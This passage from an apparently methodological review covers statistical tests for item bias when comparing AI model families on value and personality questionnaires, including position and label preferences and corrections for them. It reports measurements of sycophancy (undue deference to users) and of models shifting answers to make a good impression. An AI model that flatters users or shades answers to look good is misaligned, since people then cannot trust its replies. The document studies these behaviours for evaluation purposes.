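Swahili had the highest rate on both benchmarks, tied with Telugu on MGSM. The average shift across the two benchmarks would change a 50% chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. The DIF percentages exclude the anchors. If no anchor has DIF, about 36% of all MGSM items and 24% of all Global MMLU items do. Because many open models are related, the significance tests probably understate the uncertainty.

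The groups in this analysis are languages, and the same models answer every version. If a bad translation makes a problem harder for all models, the item shows DIF between English and Swahili but no bias between model families. The figures therefore don't mean that a third or half of items would favour one family over another, and they aren't direct evidence about items that measure values.

An item can keep its intended meaning for most readers of a benchmark and still behave differently in another language. Discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones, was even less stable across languages than difficulty. On a scale where 1 means that all languages rank the items identically, agreement on MGSM was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination when the researchers estimated both. On Global MMLU, difficulty was less consistent in business, the humanities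 and social sciences than in science and medicine. Value items are more like those in business, the humanities and social sciences, so they may be less stable too.

To find item bias between model families with the same data, an analyst would have to check whether an item shifts more from English to Swahili for one family than for another. The study doesn't report this comparison, and splitting its about 100 models by family would leave few in each group.

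## Statistical tests for item bias across many models

The experiments so far compare a model with itself after changing one thing, such as the option order or the language. Often an evaluator has only a table of finished results, with a row for each model, a column for each item and a 1 wherever the model picked the keyed option. The evaluator can then use statistical tests to look for items on which one model family does better or worse than its answers to the other items predict.

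### One test, step by step

Suppose 160 models, 80 from each of two families, have answered 20 dilemmas about fairness, and an analyst wants to check item 7. The analyst first needs a stand-in for the trait. The usual choice is the rest score, which is the number of keyed options a model picked on the other 19 items. The analyst then compares the families only among models with similar rest scores. Here are invented results with two levels (a real analysis would normally use more):

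| Rest score | Family 1 picks the fair option | Family 2 picks the fair option | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 24 of 60 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2.67 |
| 10–19 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 2.67 |
| All models | 40 of 80 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 1.00 |

The families pick the fair option equally often overall, but Family 1 picks it more often at both rest-score levels. The overall rates are equal because most of Family 1's models have low rest scores.

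The Mantel–Haenszel test combines the levels into one odds ratio. At each level, let a and b be the numbers of Family 1 models that pick the keyed option and the other option, c and d the same numbers for Family 2, and n the total. Then

α = Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n) = 9.6 / 3.6 = 2.67.

The item favours Family 1 by 0.98 logits, an odds ratio of 2.67. This bias is large under a widely used rule, which sets the threshold at a twofold difference in odds. The p-value is about 0.036.

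The last step is to correct for the number of tests, because testing 20 unbiased items at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by 20, which gives a threshold of 0.0025, and item 7's p-value is well above that. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.0025, the second smallest with 0.005, and so on. Item 7 would be flagged only if at least 14 other items had p-values about as low.

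The Mantel–Haenszel test can miss an item that favours one family at low trait levels and the other at high levels. Logistic regression can find it. With R for the rest score and G for the family (0 or 1), the analyst fits

log-odds of the keyed option = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>R + β<sub>2</sub>G + β<sub>3</sub>RG.

A nonzero β<sub>2</sub> with a zero β<sub>3</sub> indicates uniform DIF, and a nonzero β<sub>3</sub> indicates non-uniform DIF. Without the rest score, the regression would only compare averages.

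*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to a 22-item chemistry exam and a 40-item university entrance exam. It compared students with chatbots, not one model family with another. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic completed each exam 20 times. The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 17 chemistry items and 29 entrance-exam items. The regression, which also required a minimum improvement in fit, flagged ten items on each exam.

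The Mantel–Haenszel test also flagged all 20 items that the regression flagged, but the published directions are opposite for every one. On chemistry question 6, for example, 92% of students and 48% of chatbots answered correctly, although the two groups had similar overall scores. The regression results list this item as a disadvantage for chatbots, while the Mantel–Haenszel results list it as an advantage. An inverted odds ratio would produce this pattern, so an analyst should check the direction of every flagged item against the raw counts.

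To estimate the rate of false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues created 50 placebo datasets in which randomly chosen students replaced the chatbots. These datasets probably understate the rate, because the 120 chatbot answer sheets for each exam came from only six models, whereas every placebo sheet came from a different student. An analyst could run the same check with randomly formed "families" of models, but the random groups must have the same structure as the real ones.

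### The choice of anchors

Matching on the rest score treats all the other items as anchors and assumes that any bias on them cancels out. Suppose instead that Family 1 adds 1 logit to option A, and that the fair option is A on 14 of the 20 items and B on six. The true bias is then +1 logit on the 14 items and −1 on the six, which averages (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4 logits. Matching removes this average, so the items keyed A appear biased by about +0.6 logits and those keyed B by about −1.4.

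The usual remedy is purification, in which the analyst drops the items with the largest apparent bias, recalculates the matching scores and tests again. In this example, that removes the six items keyed B. The remaining 14 give consistent results, so they look like good anchors. The analyst then overestimates Family 1's trait by 1 logit and concludes that the items keyed B are biased by −2 logits.

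Purification works when most items are unbiased, but the analyst can't check this from the same table. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* chooses anchors for their stable difficulty ranks. This method has the same weakness, because a bias that most items share looks like stability.

With language models, an analyst can choose anchor items by experiment, running each item in both option orders and with different labels and wordings, then keeping only those on which no model family's answers change. This method doesn't detect a memorised answer that survives all these variations. It also tends to select items with lopsided answers, which provide little information about the trait, though a longer questionnaire can partly make up for that.

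### Factor analysis and the levels of invariance

Factor analysis looks for bias in the correlations between items. For group g and item i, it assumes that the answer X depends on the trait ξ as

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>gi</sub> + λ<sub>gi</sub>ξ + ε<sub>gi</sub>.

The loading λ is how strongly the answer follows the trait, the intercept α is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and ε is noise. Multi-group factor analysis fits this equation to all groups together and adds one restriction at a time:

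| Level of invariance | Also has to be equal in every group | What an analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | Only the general structure |
| Metric | The loadings | How the trait relates to other measures |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average trait levels |
| Strict | The amount of noise in each item | Raw scores, including their spread |

If the fit clearly worsens at some step, the analyst looks for the items responsible. Unequal intercepts correspond to uniform DIF and unequal loadings to non-uniform DIF. A fixed preference for option A mainly changes the intercepts, so a test that stops after comparing loadings will largely miss it.

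In 2023, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 failed at the first level. The models completed a 60-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times in each of several settings, mostly while playing short personas ("I love to hike"). When people answer the questionnaire, the items form five blocks, one for each trait. No model's answers formed these blocks in any setting, and in one setting Llama 2's formed only two groups. The loadings for Llama and GPT therefore didn't refer to the same traits, so they couldn't be meaningfully compared.

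One likely reason is that the models tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite. On another questionnaire, which used a five-point scale, the researchers reversed the scores of reverse-keyed items. Forward-keyed items still scored higher than reverse-keyed ones, by 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. Among about a million people, the average difference was close to zero.

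When the models answered without a persona or a preset first answer, their answers varied too little for any factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. Factor analysis needs respondents who differ from one another, so this is a serious obstacle to studying models' own dispositions.

Newer models imitate the human structure better. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* had four models answer the 44-item Big Five Inventory in the role of real people from a US dataset of 2,058 participants. The models received seven kinds of profile, ranging from demographics alone to a full psychological profile. Google's Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five expected groups of items with all seven kinds, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with four, DeepSeek V4-Flash with three and Qwen 3.5 Plus with one. No model's loadings matched the human loadings with any kind of profile. The questionnaire, profiles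 and statistical method all differ from those in the 2023 study, so better models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

These are network loadings, which measure the total strength of an item's links to the other items in its group. The researchers didn't test intercepts, arguing that these would differ automatically because simulated answers vary so much less than people's.

The differences between pairs of models on 16 to 22 of the 44 loadings, mentioned in the first section, come from profiles with demographics alone. But a model's loadings also change with the profile:

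| Model | Loadings that differ from people's, demographics only | Loadings that change within the model, demographics against full profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 27 of 44 | 27 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27 of 44 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 27 of 43 | 11 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 20 of 35 | 21 |

For Gemma and gpt-oss, using a fuller profile changed more loadings than switching to any other model did, so the 16 to 22 differences are not a fixed property of the models. Some of these differences may also be small, since a sample of this size makes small gaps significant, including a gap of 0.07 in one comparison with people.

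One possible cause is a tendency to answer regardless of an item's content, which Meyer and colleagues found in models that answered as themselves. Qwen's results fit this explanation. Before comparing loadings, the analysis dropped nine of Qwen's items because they didn't group as expected, and these included all eight reverse-keyed items for agreeableness and conscientiousness.

All four models were playing other people, so these differences aren't evidence about the models' own dispositions. The design solves the matching problem for simulated people because every model plays the same people, whose trait levels are known. Analysts don't have known trait levels for the models themselves.

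### A shared map of models and items

The tests above require the analyst to name the groups in advance. The latent space item response model, which Luo and colleagues fitted to the benchmark records described in the theory section, can reveal groups that nobody had specified. It sets the log-odds that model m answers item i correctly to

θ<sub>m</sub> + β<sub>i</sub> − d(z<sub>m</sub>, w<sub>i</sub>),

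where θ is the model's overall level, β is the item's easiness, and d is the distance between the model's position z and the item's position w on a two-dimensional map. If θ + β is 1, the chance of a correct answer is 62% at a distance of 0.5 and 12% at a distance of 3. A model therefore lands near the items on which it succeeds more often than its overall level and their easiness would predict. Items also land near each other when the same models do unexpectedly well on them.

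On a task about following directions, the items formed two clusters, one containing the 145 items whose correct answer was "No" and the other the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". Luo and colleagues measured such clustering on a scale where 0 means that neighbouring items share a correct answer only as often as expected by chance and 1 means that they always do. The score was 0.96 for yes-or-no items, 0.89 for true-or-false items and 0.37 for items answered with a letter.

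As with the answer terms in the theory section, the clusters may partly reflect the questions' content. A second experiment on 18 models and 2,399 items showed that the scoring method also contributes. With the same labelled prompt, clustering was 0.09 higher (0.06 without the smallest model) when the researchers compared the labels' probabilities than when they compared those of the full option texts.

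But when Luo and colleagues reassigned the labels, the models kept the same option in 57% of cases and the same label in only 19%, which suggests that they didn't simply stick to certain letters. The options stayed in the same order, so some of that 57% may reflect a preference for position.

An analyst could use the same map for trait items by marking each model's family and the letter of each item's keyed option. If Qwen models lay near the items keyed A and Llama models near those keyed B, a label or position preference would be the first thing to check. But the method needs a large table, and the nine models and 18 dilemmas in the study by Won and colleagues would supply only 162 results for about 80 parameters.

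### Do developers leave a signature?

Bosnjakovic (2026) looked for differences between developers' models that recur across many scales in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*. Up to 18 models from six developers filled blanks in short passages by choosing from five options, ranging from the least to the most of a trait. Other models had written and filtered the items. On 14 of the scales, one end counts as a failing, such as overconfidence or sycophancy (undue deference to the user).

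Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers whose models were tested on every scale. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all scales give the same ranking, was 0.53, far above chance (p = 0.000006). Anthropic had the fewest failings, with an average rank of 1.6, and Meta had the most, with 4.5. On three opinion scales with no right or wrong end, such as attitudes to economic inequality, the rankings agreed no better than chance (W = 0.29, p = 0.48).

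Five of the 14 scales measure forms of sycophancy and one appears twice, so the scales are not 14 independent pieces of evidence. Recalculating W from the published ranks for the other eight scales gives 0.46 (p ≈ 0.005), so the agreement doesn't depend on the overlap.

The consistent ranking could still come from answering habits. The options appeared in shuffled order, so a model that ignores their content, for example by always picking the first, will average about 3 on the five-point scale. On 13 of the 14 scales, the average over all models was between 1.5 and 2.5, with higher scores counting as worse. A model that ignores the content more often will therefore look worse on all 13. The averages on the opinion scales were closer to 3, so the same habit would have less effect on them, and the consistent ranking disappeared on those scales.

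Bosnjakovic also reversed one scale, which measures false balance (treating weak and strong evidence as equal), using new items. OpenAI still scored best and Meta worst. Ignoring the items' content could also produce this ranking, because it pulls scores toward 3 from either end. Meta's average was closer to 3 than OpenAI's on both the original scale (1.67 against 1.32) and the reversed one (4.12 against 4.51).

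Meta's rank depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, which picked A on 92% of items in Ovcharov's experiment. That model averaged 2.23 on false balance, while Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.34, a better score than any Anthropic model's. Without the smaller model, Meta would move from fifth place to third on false balance but stay last on moral sycophancy.

A simple calculation suggests that ignoring the options' content isn't the whole explanation. If Llama 3.1 8B answered like the 70B model except when it ignored that content, it would have to ignore it on 34% of items on one sycophancy scale and 85% on a scale about AI consciousness. A single fixed habit wouldn't vary that much between scales.

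Anthropic's three models come from different generations but differed by only 0.05 to 0.22 points on the four scales with published model averages. This suggests that they have something in common, but Bosnjakovic acknowledges that "developer" covers training data, tokenizer, later training and system settings. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a provider's deployment policies can change behaviour independently of the base model.

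Meta's position therefore looks at least partly like an artefact, while the order of the other developers could reflect dispositions, artefacts or both. Running each item in several option orders would help to separate the two. Bosnjakovic used only one order and ran each item once per model.

### Few families and many relatives

In the worked example, 160 models gave a p-value of 0.036. If many of them descended from the same few base models, the table might contain only as much information as one built from 16 unrelated models. The test statistic would then fall about tenfold, and the p-value would rise to about 0.5.

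A more cautious analyst could keep one model from each separately trained line and check how often randomly reassigning the models to families produces a gap at least as large. With three models in each of two families, there are only 20 possible groupings, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 20 items takes at least six models per family. Models from one developer usually share data and training methods, so even six may provide less evidence than six independent models would.

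Repeated runs make the results for the tested models more precise but don't add any models. They are enough if the evaluator wants to compare only those models, as Bosnjakovic does with each developer's line-up, but they don't support a claim about the developer's next release. The result can also depend on the comparison group, a limit that *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* acknowledges for its own method.

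Testing more models would not reveal a bias that is the same on every item, because the choice equation makes the same predictions for such a bias as for a difference in the trait. The tests also don't show why an item was flagged. If a fairness item favours Qwen over Llama, the reason could be the letter of the keyed option, a memorised answer or a second trait, such as deference to rules. The analyst can test these causes one at a time by rerunning the flagged items in both option orders and in new wordings. A random sample of unflagged items needs the same reruns, since a bias common to all items raises no flags.

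## Trials of corrections

A correction can make each model's answers steadier without making two model families comparable. If it removes most of one family's habit and little of another's, or weakens one family's real preferences more, it creates a new difference. Researchers have tested four corrections in enough detail to check for this:

| Correction | Removes | Leaves | Needs | Can distort |
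|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over both option orders | Average position preference | Anything unrelated to order | Text only, twice the requests | Preferences of models that follow position |
| Divide out an estimated letter preference | The average preference for a letter in its usual place | Preferences that vary between items | Letter probabilities or many replies | Items with an unusual letter preference |
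| Replace letters with dashes, match the full answer | Label preference | Position preference | Text only | Accuracy of some models |
| Pair equally desirable statements | Much of the pull towards desirable answers | Position, memorised items | Desirability ratings, a statistical item model | Recovery of the trait |

None of them deals with the chat template, the language or the amount of reasoning.

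### Averaging over both orders

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model judge favours answers from its own family. Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders. The researchers averaged the two verdicts, so a pair counted as a tie if the winner changed with the order.

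The winner changed on 55.4% of pairs overall (42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma). Random inconsistency can't explain Gemma's rate, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time changes the winner with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q changes the winner with probability q² + (1 − q)², which matches Gemma's rate when q is about 0.88.

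Averaging the verdicts from both orders stops position-following from favouring either side, but it also erases any real preference on the pairs it turns into ties. Judges gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than other families, and the difference was 21.1 points on the pairs where both orders produced the same winner. Awuni and colleagues don't treat the larger figure as a corrected estimate, because restricting the data to those pairs keeps many more of Qwen's verdicts than Gemma's.

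The loss therefore differs between models. Ignoring ties in single verdicts, Qwen judges 58% of its pairs consistently and Gemma 21%. Suppose each chooses its own family's answer on 60% of those pairs. After averaging, Qwen supports its own family 55.8% of the time and Gemma 52.1%, although their preferences are equally strong on the pairs they judge consistently.

Averaging can also make a family look biased when it isn't. To measure favouritism, the study compares the support a family's answers get from their own judge with the support they get from the other three. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support and the others gave them 42.1%, a lift of 7.6 points. But a Yi judge that always picked the first answer would give every family 50%, producing a lift of 7.9 points without any favouritism. The same effect would account for 4.1 of Gemma's 8.4 points. It can't explain Qwen's lift,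 because the other judges already gave Qwen's answers more than 50% support (54.4%, compared with 62.0% from Qwen). The study's controls for answer quality assume that all judges respond equally strongly to quality, so they don't rule out this explanation for Yi and Gemma.

For value dilemmas, Won and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside any averaged score, how often a model gives the same majority letter in both layouts. Through its usual client, Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 11 of 18 dilemmas and Claude Sonnet 5 on nine. With 20 replies per layout, a model with no preference would do so on about six. Eleven is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.017), but nine could be (p ≈ 0.12). After averaging, a model that always picks the same letter appears to favor neither option, so disagreements about which option is better are more reliable than differences in strength of preference.

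### Dividing out a letter preference

The cheapest correction would be an instruction, but when Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly, the spread in its accuracy across answer letters rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. They proposed a method called PriDe instead, which estimates how much a model favours each letter and removes that preference from its answers:

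1. Take a small random sample of the items, such as 5%.
2. Ask each sampled item once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once under each letter.
3. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every option has contributed once to every letter, so what differs between the letters is the model's preference for them. Rescale the results into probabilities that sum to 1.
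4. Average these probabilities over the sampled items. The result is the prior, the model's general preference for each letter.
5. Ask each remaining item once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the letter with the highest result.

If the prior is 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.40 on a new dilemma, dividing each probability by its prior gives 0.82 for A and 1.48 for B. The corrected choice is therefore B, with a probability of 0.64 after rescaling the two values to sum to 1. With two options and a 5% sample, the method needs 5% more requests than asking every item once.

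The prior combines label and position preference, because A always comes first. Estimates of the prior from 2% and 20% of the items differed little. It also transferred reasonably well between exam subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. GPT-3.5 Turbo returned no probabilities, so Zheng and colleagues approximated them with 100 sampled answers.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) compared dividing out the prior with a form of counterbalancing on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. The counterbalancing method multiplies each option's probabilities under an order and its reverse, then picks the option with the largest product. Both methods roughly halved how much accuracy depended on the letter of the correct answer. Counterbalancing also removed about a third of the cases in which a model's answer changed with the option order, while dividing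 out the prior removed almost none. Counterbalancing also left fewer reversals in the ranking of models, which makes it the better choice for comparing model families. Using both methods together narrowed the accuracy gap between letters further.

Some of the added stability came from models consistently choosing the same wrong option. Trait items can't reveal this problem because they have no wrong option. With only two options, the product is the same whichever order comes first, so the corrected answer can't change with the order. Perfect consistency after this correction is therefore not evidence that the answer reflects a preference.

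PriDe's use of a single prior is riskier on value questionnaires. Yin and colleagues found that models tended to favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. Suppose one model family favours A by 1 logit on choices between goods and B by 1 logit on choices between harms, while another favours A by 1 logit on both. If half the items are of each kind, PriDe estimates an even prior for the first family and changes nothing, but it removes the second family's whole preference for A. The two families have the same bias on choices between goods before the correction and differ by 1 logit after it.

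### Removing the letters

Nowak and colleagues replaced the letter before each option with a dash and had models answer with an option's full text. A small language model then matched each reply to the option closest in meaning. This method needs no probabilities, and it added about 3% to the running time for one model.

The "Matched-and-Dashed" protocol was tested on 13 open models and five benchmarks, with the correct answer moved to each position in turn. On average, the variance of a model's accuracy across positions fell to a third of its value with lettered options, but it rose in 15 of the 65 combinations of model and benchmark. In the table, a ratio below 1 means accuracy depended less on position under the new protocol. The accuracy figures are for CommonsenseQA with the options in their original order.

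| Model | Variance ratio, five benchmarks | Accuracy with letters (%) | Accuracy with dashes (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 42.9 | 52.7 | +9.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.18 | 74.3 | 72.2 | −2.0 |
| Phi-4 | 0.43 | 83.1 | 78.0 | −5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 80.7 | 81.9 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 75.6 | 75.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.00 | 86.2 | 85.3 | −1.0 |

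Phi-4 was 2.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 27B when the answer options had letters, but 3.9 points behind when they had dashes. The accuracy figures can't show whether the protocol removed an unfair advantage from Phi-4 or made the task harder for that model.

Part of the gain in stability may not carry over to value questionnaires, because value dilemmas usually come without worked examples. On four of the benchmarks, the prompt included worked examples whose correct answers moved to the same position as the test item's, so a model could score well by copying the pattern. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the examples stayed fixed, and variance fell by half on average.

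Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol doesn't correct position preference. On their nonsense questions, gpt-oss-20b's average score fell from 95% with letters to 54% with dashes. Chance is 25%, so the model could still exploit something about the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found stronger position preferences when they replaced A and B with less familiar letters. An evaluator who uses dashes should therefore still present both orders. Matching by meaning is risky when the two options of a dilemma differ by a single "not", so an exact text match should come first.

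### Pairing equally desirable statements

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* deals with the tendency to pick whatever sounds best, whereas the corrections above deal with how an item presents its answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of 100 personality statements from 1 to 9. The researchers dropped two statements about voting and built 30 pairs from the rest. The statements in each pair are about different traits, and their ratings differ by at most 0.18. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00. The test-taker uses a seven-point scale to indicate which statement fits better and by how much.

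Counting how often each trait wins would give every model the same total, so no model could score higher than another on all traits. The researchers therefore fitted a model in which the log-odds of a rating of k or higher, towards the right-hand statement, are

(μ<sub>right</sub> − μ<sub>left</sub>) / √2 − κ<sub>k</sub>.

Here μ is the trait level multiplied by how strongly the statement reflects that trait, and κ<sub>k</sub> is the pair's threshold for that rating.

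Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 50 personas with known trait levels. They answered once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make a good impression. When the models rated the statements one at a time, the instructions to make a good impression significantly shifted scores towards the desirable end for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models chose between statements in matched pairs, scores shifted significantly for only four combinations.

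The pairs often recovered the personas' assigned traits less well than single ratings did, although most correlations between assigned and estimated levels stayed above 0.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pairs, because pairing the same 60 statements produced only 30 answers. The remaining distortion and the loss of recovery both varied between models, so a smaller gap between two model families could mean less distortion or a weaker signal from one of them.

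The study also assumes, without testing it, that the items work alike across model families, because it fitted one set of item parameters to all nine models. If Claude models find a statement more attractive than GPT models with the same trait level do, the difference will appear in the trait estimates. The desirability ratings could have the same problem, since they came from two of the nine models tested. Both raters' scores for a separate set of 100 trait words correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, but that doesn't show that the paired statements are equally desirable to Claude models.

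### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, gives more weight to fairness than GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons and returns only text. The following protocol draws on the evidence in this and earlier sections, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Items | 40 new dilemmas, written by people and kept private, each in two wordings; published dilemmas scored separately |
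| Orders and labels | All four layouts: fair option first or second, labelled A or B |
| Template | Qwen's own chat template; the same one-sentence system prompt for both models |
| Reasoning | Thinking mode on for Qwen; two effort levels for Astra, reported separately; tokens recorded |
| Scoring | Text for both models, read from a final line that names the letter; 200 replies per model checked by hand; refusals reported as a third outcome |
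| Language | English, then Spanish in two independent translations |
| Replies | Ten per layout and wording, or 80 per dilemma in each language at each effort level, with both models run over the same days |

The evaluator could read Qwen's letter probabilities but shouldn't use them for the main comparison, because Astra has none and Qwen's would reflect only one piece of reasoning. Keeping the letters in four layouts takes twice as many requests as using dashes in two orders, but it lets the evaluator measure both label and position preferences.

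With 80 replies, the evaluator can detect a bias of about one logit on a single dilemma. Smaller biases will show only in averages over many items.

Suppose Qwen picks the fair option 55% of the time and Astra 75%. Before interpreting the gap, the evaluator counts the dilemmas on which each model's majority letter stays the same whether the fair option is A or B. With 40 replies for each labelling of each dilemma, a model with no preferences would keep the same majority letter on about 15 of the 40 dilemmas, and would do so on 21 or more only about 5% of the time. If Qwen keeps the same letter on 26 dilemmas and Astra on five, Qwen's 55% mostly reflects a habit of choosing by letter, and the 20-point gap doesn't measure a difference in fairness.

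Dropping Qwen's 26 dilemmas would repeat the selection problem in the judge study. A safer result is a list of dilemmas on which the two models clearly favour opposite options, with each disagreement confirmed by fresh replies. If the models disagree in English and in both Spanish translations, the wording of any one version is unlikely to be the cause.

Several sources of bias remain uncontrolled. OpenAI applies its own template and may add instructions that the evaluator can't see. The two tokenizers split the dilemmas differently. The models do different amounts of reasoning, and the evaluator can't set Astra's temperature to match Qwen's, so the strength of their preferences isn't directly comparable. The protocol also has no anchor items known to be unbiased, so it can't detect a bias shared by every dilemma. The dilemmas may also measure something besides fairness.

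The result would describe two models under these settings. Adding Qwen3-14B and GPT-6.1 Sol could show whether the difference also appears between other models from the same developers, but four models are too few for a statistical claim about model families.
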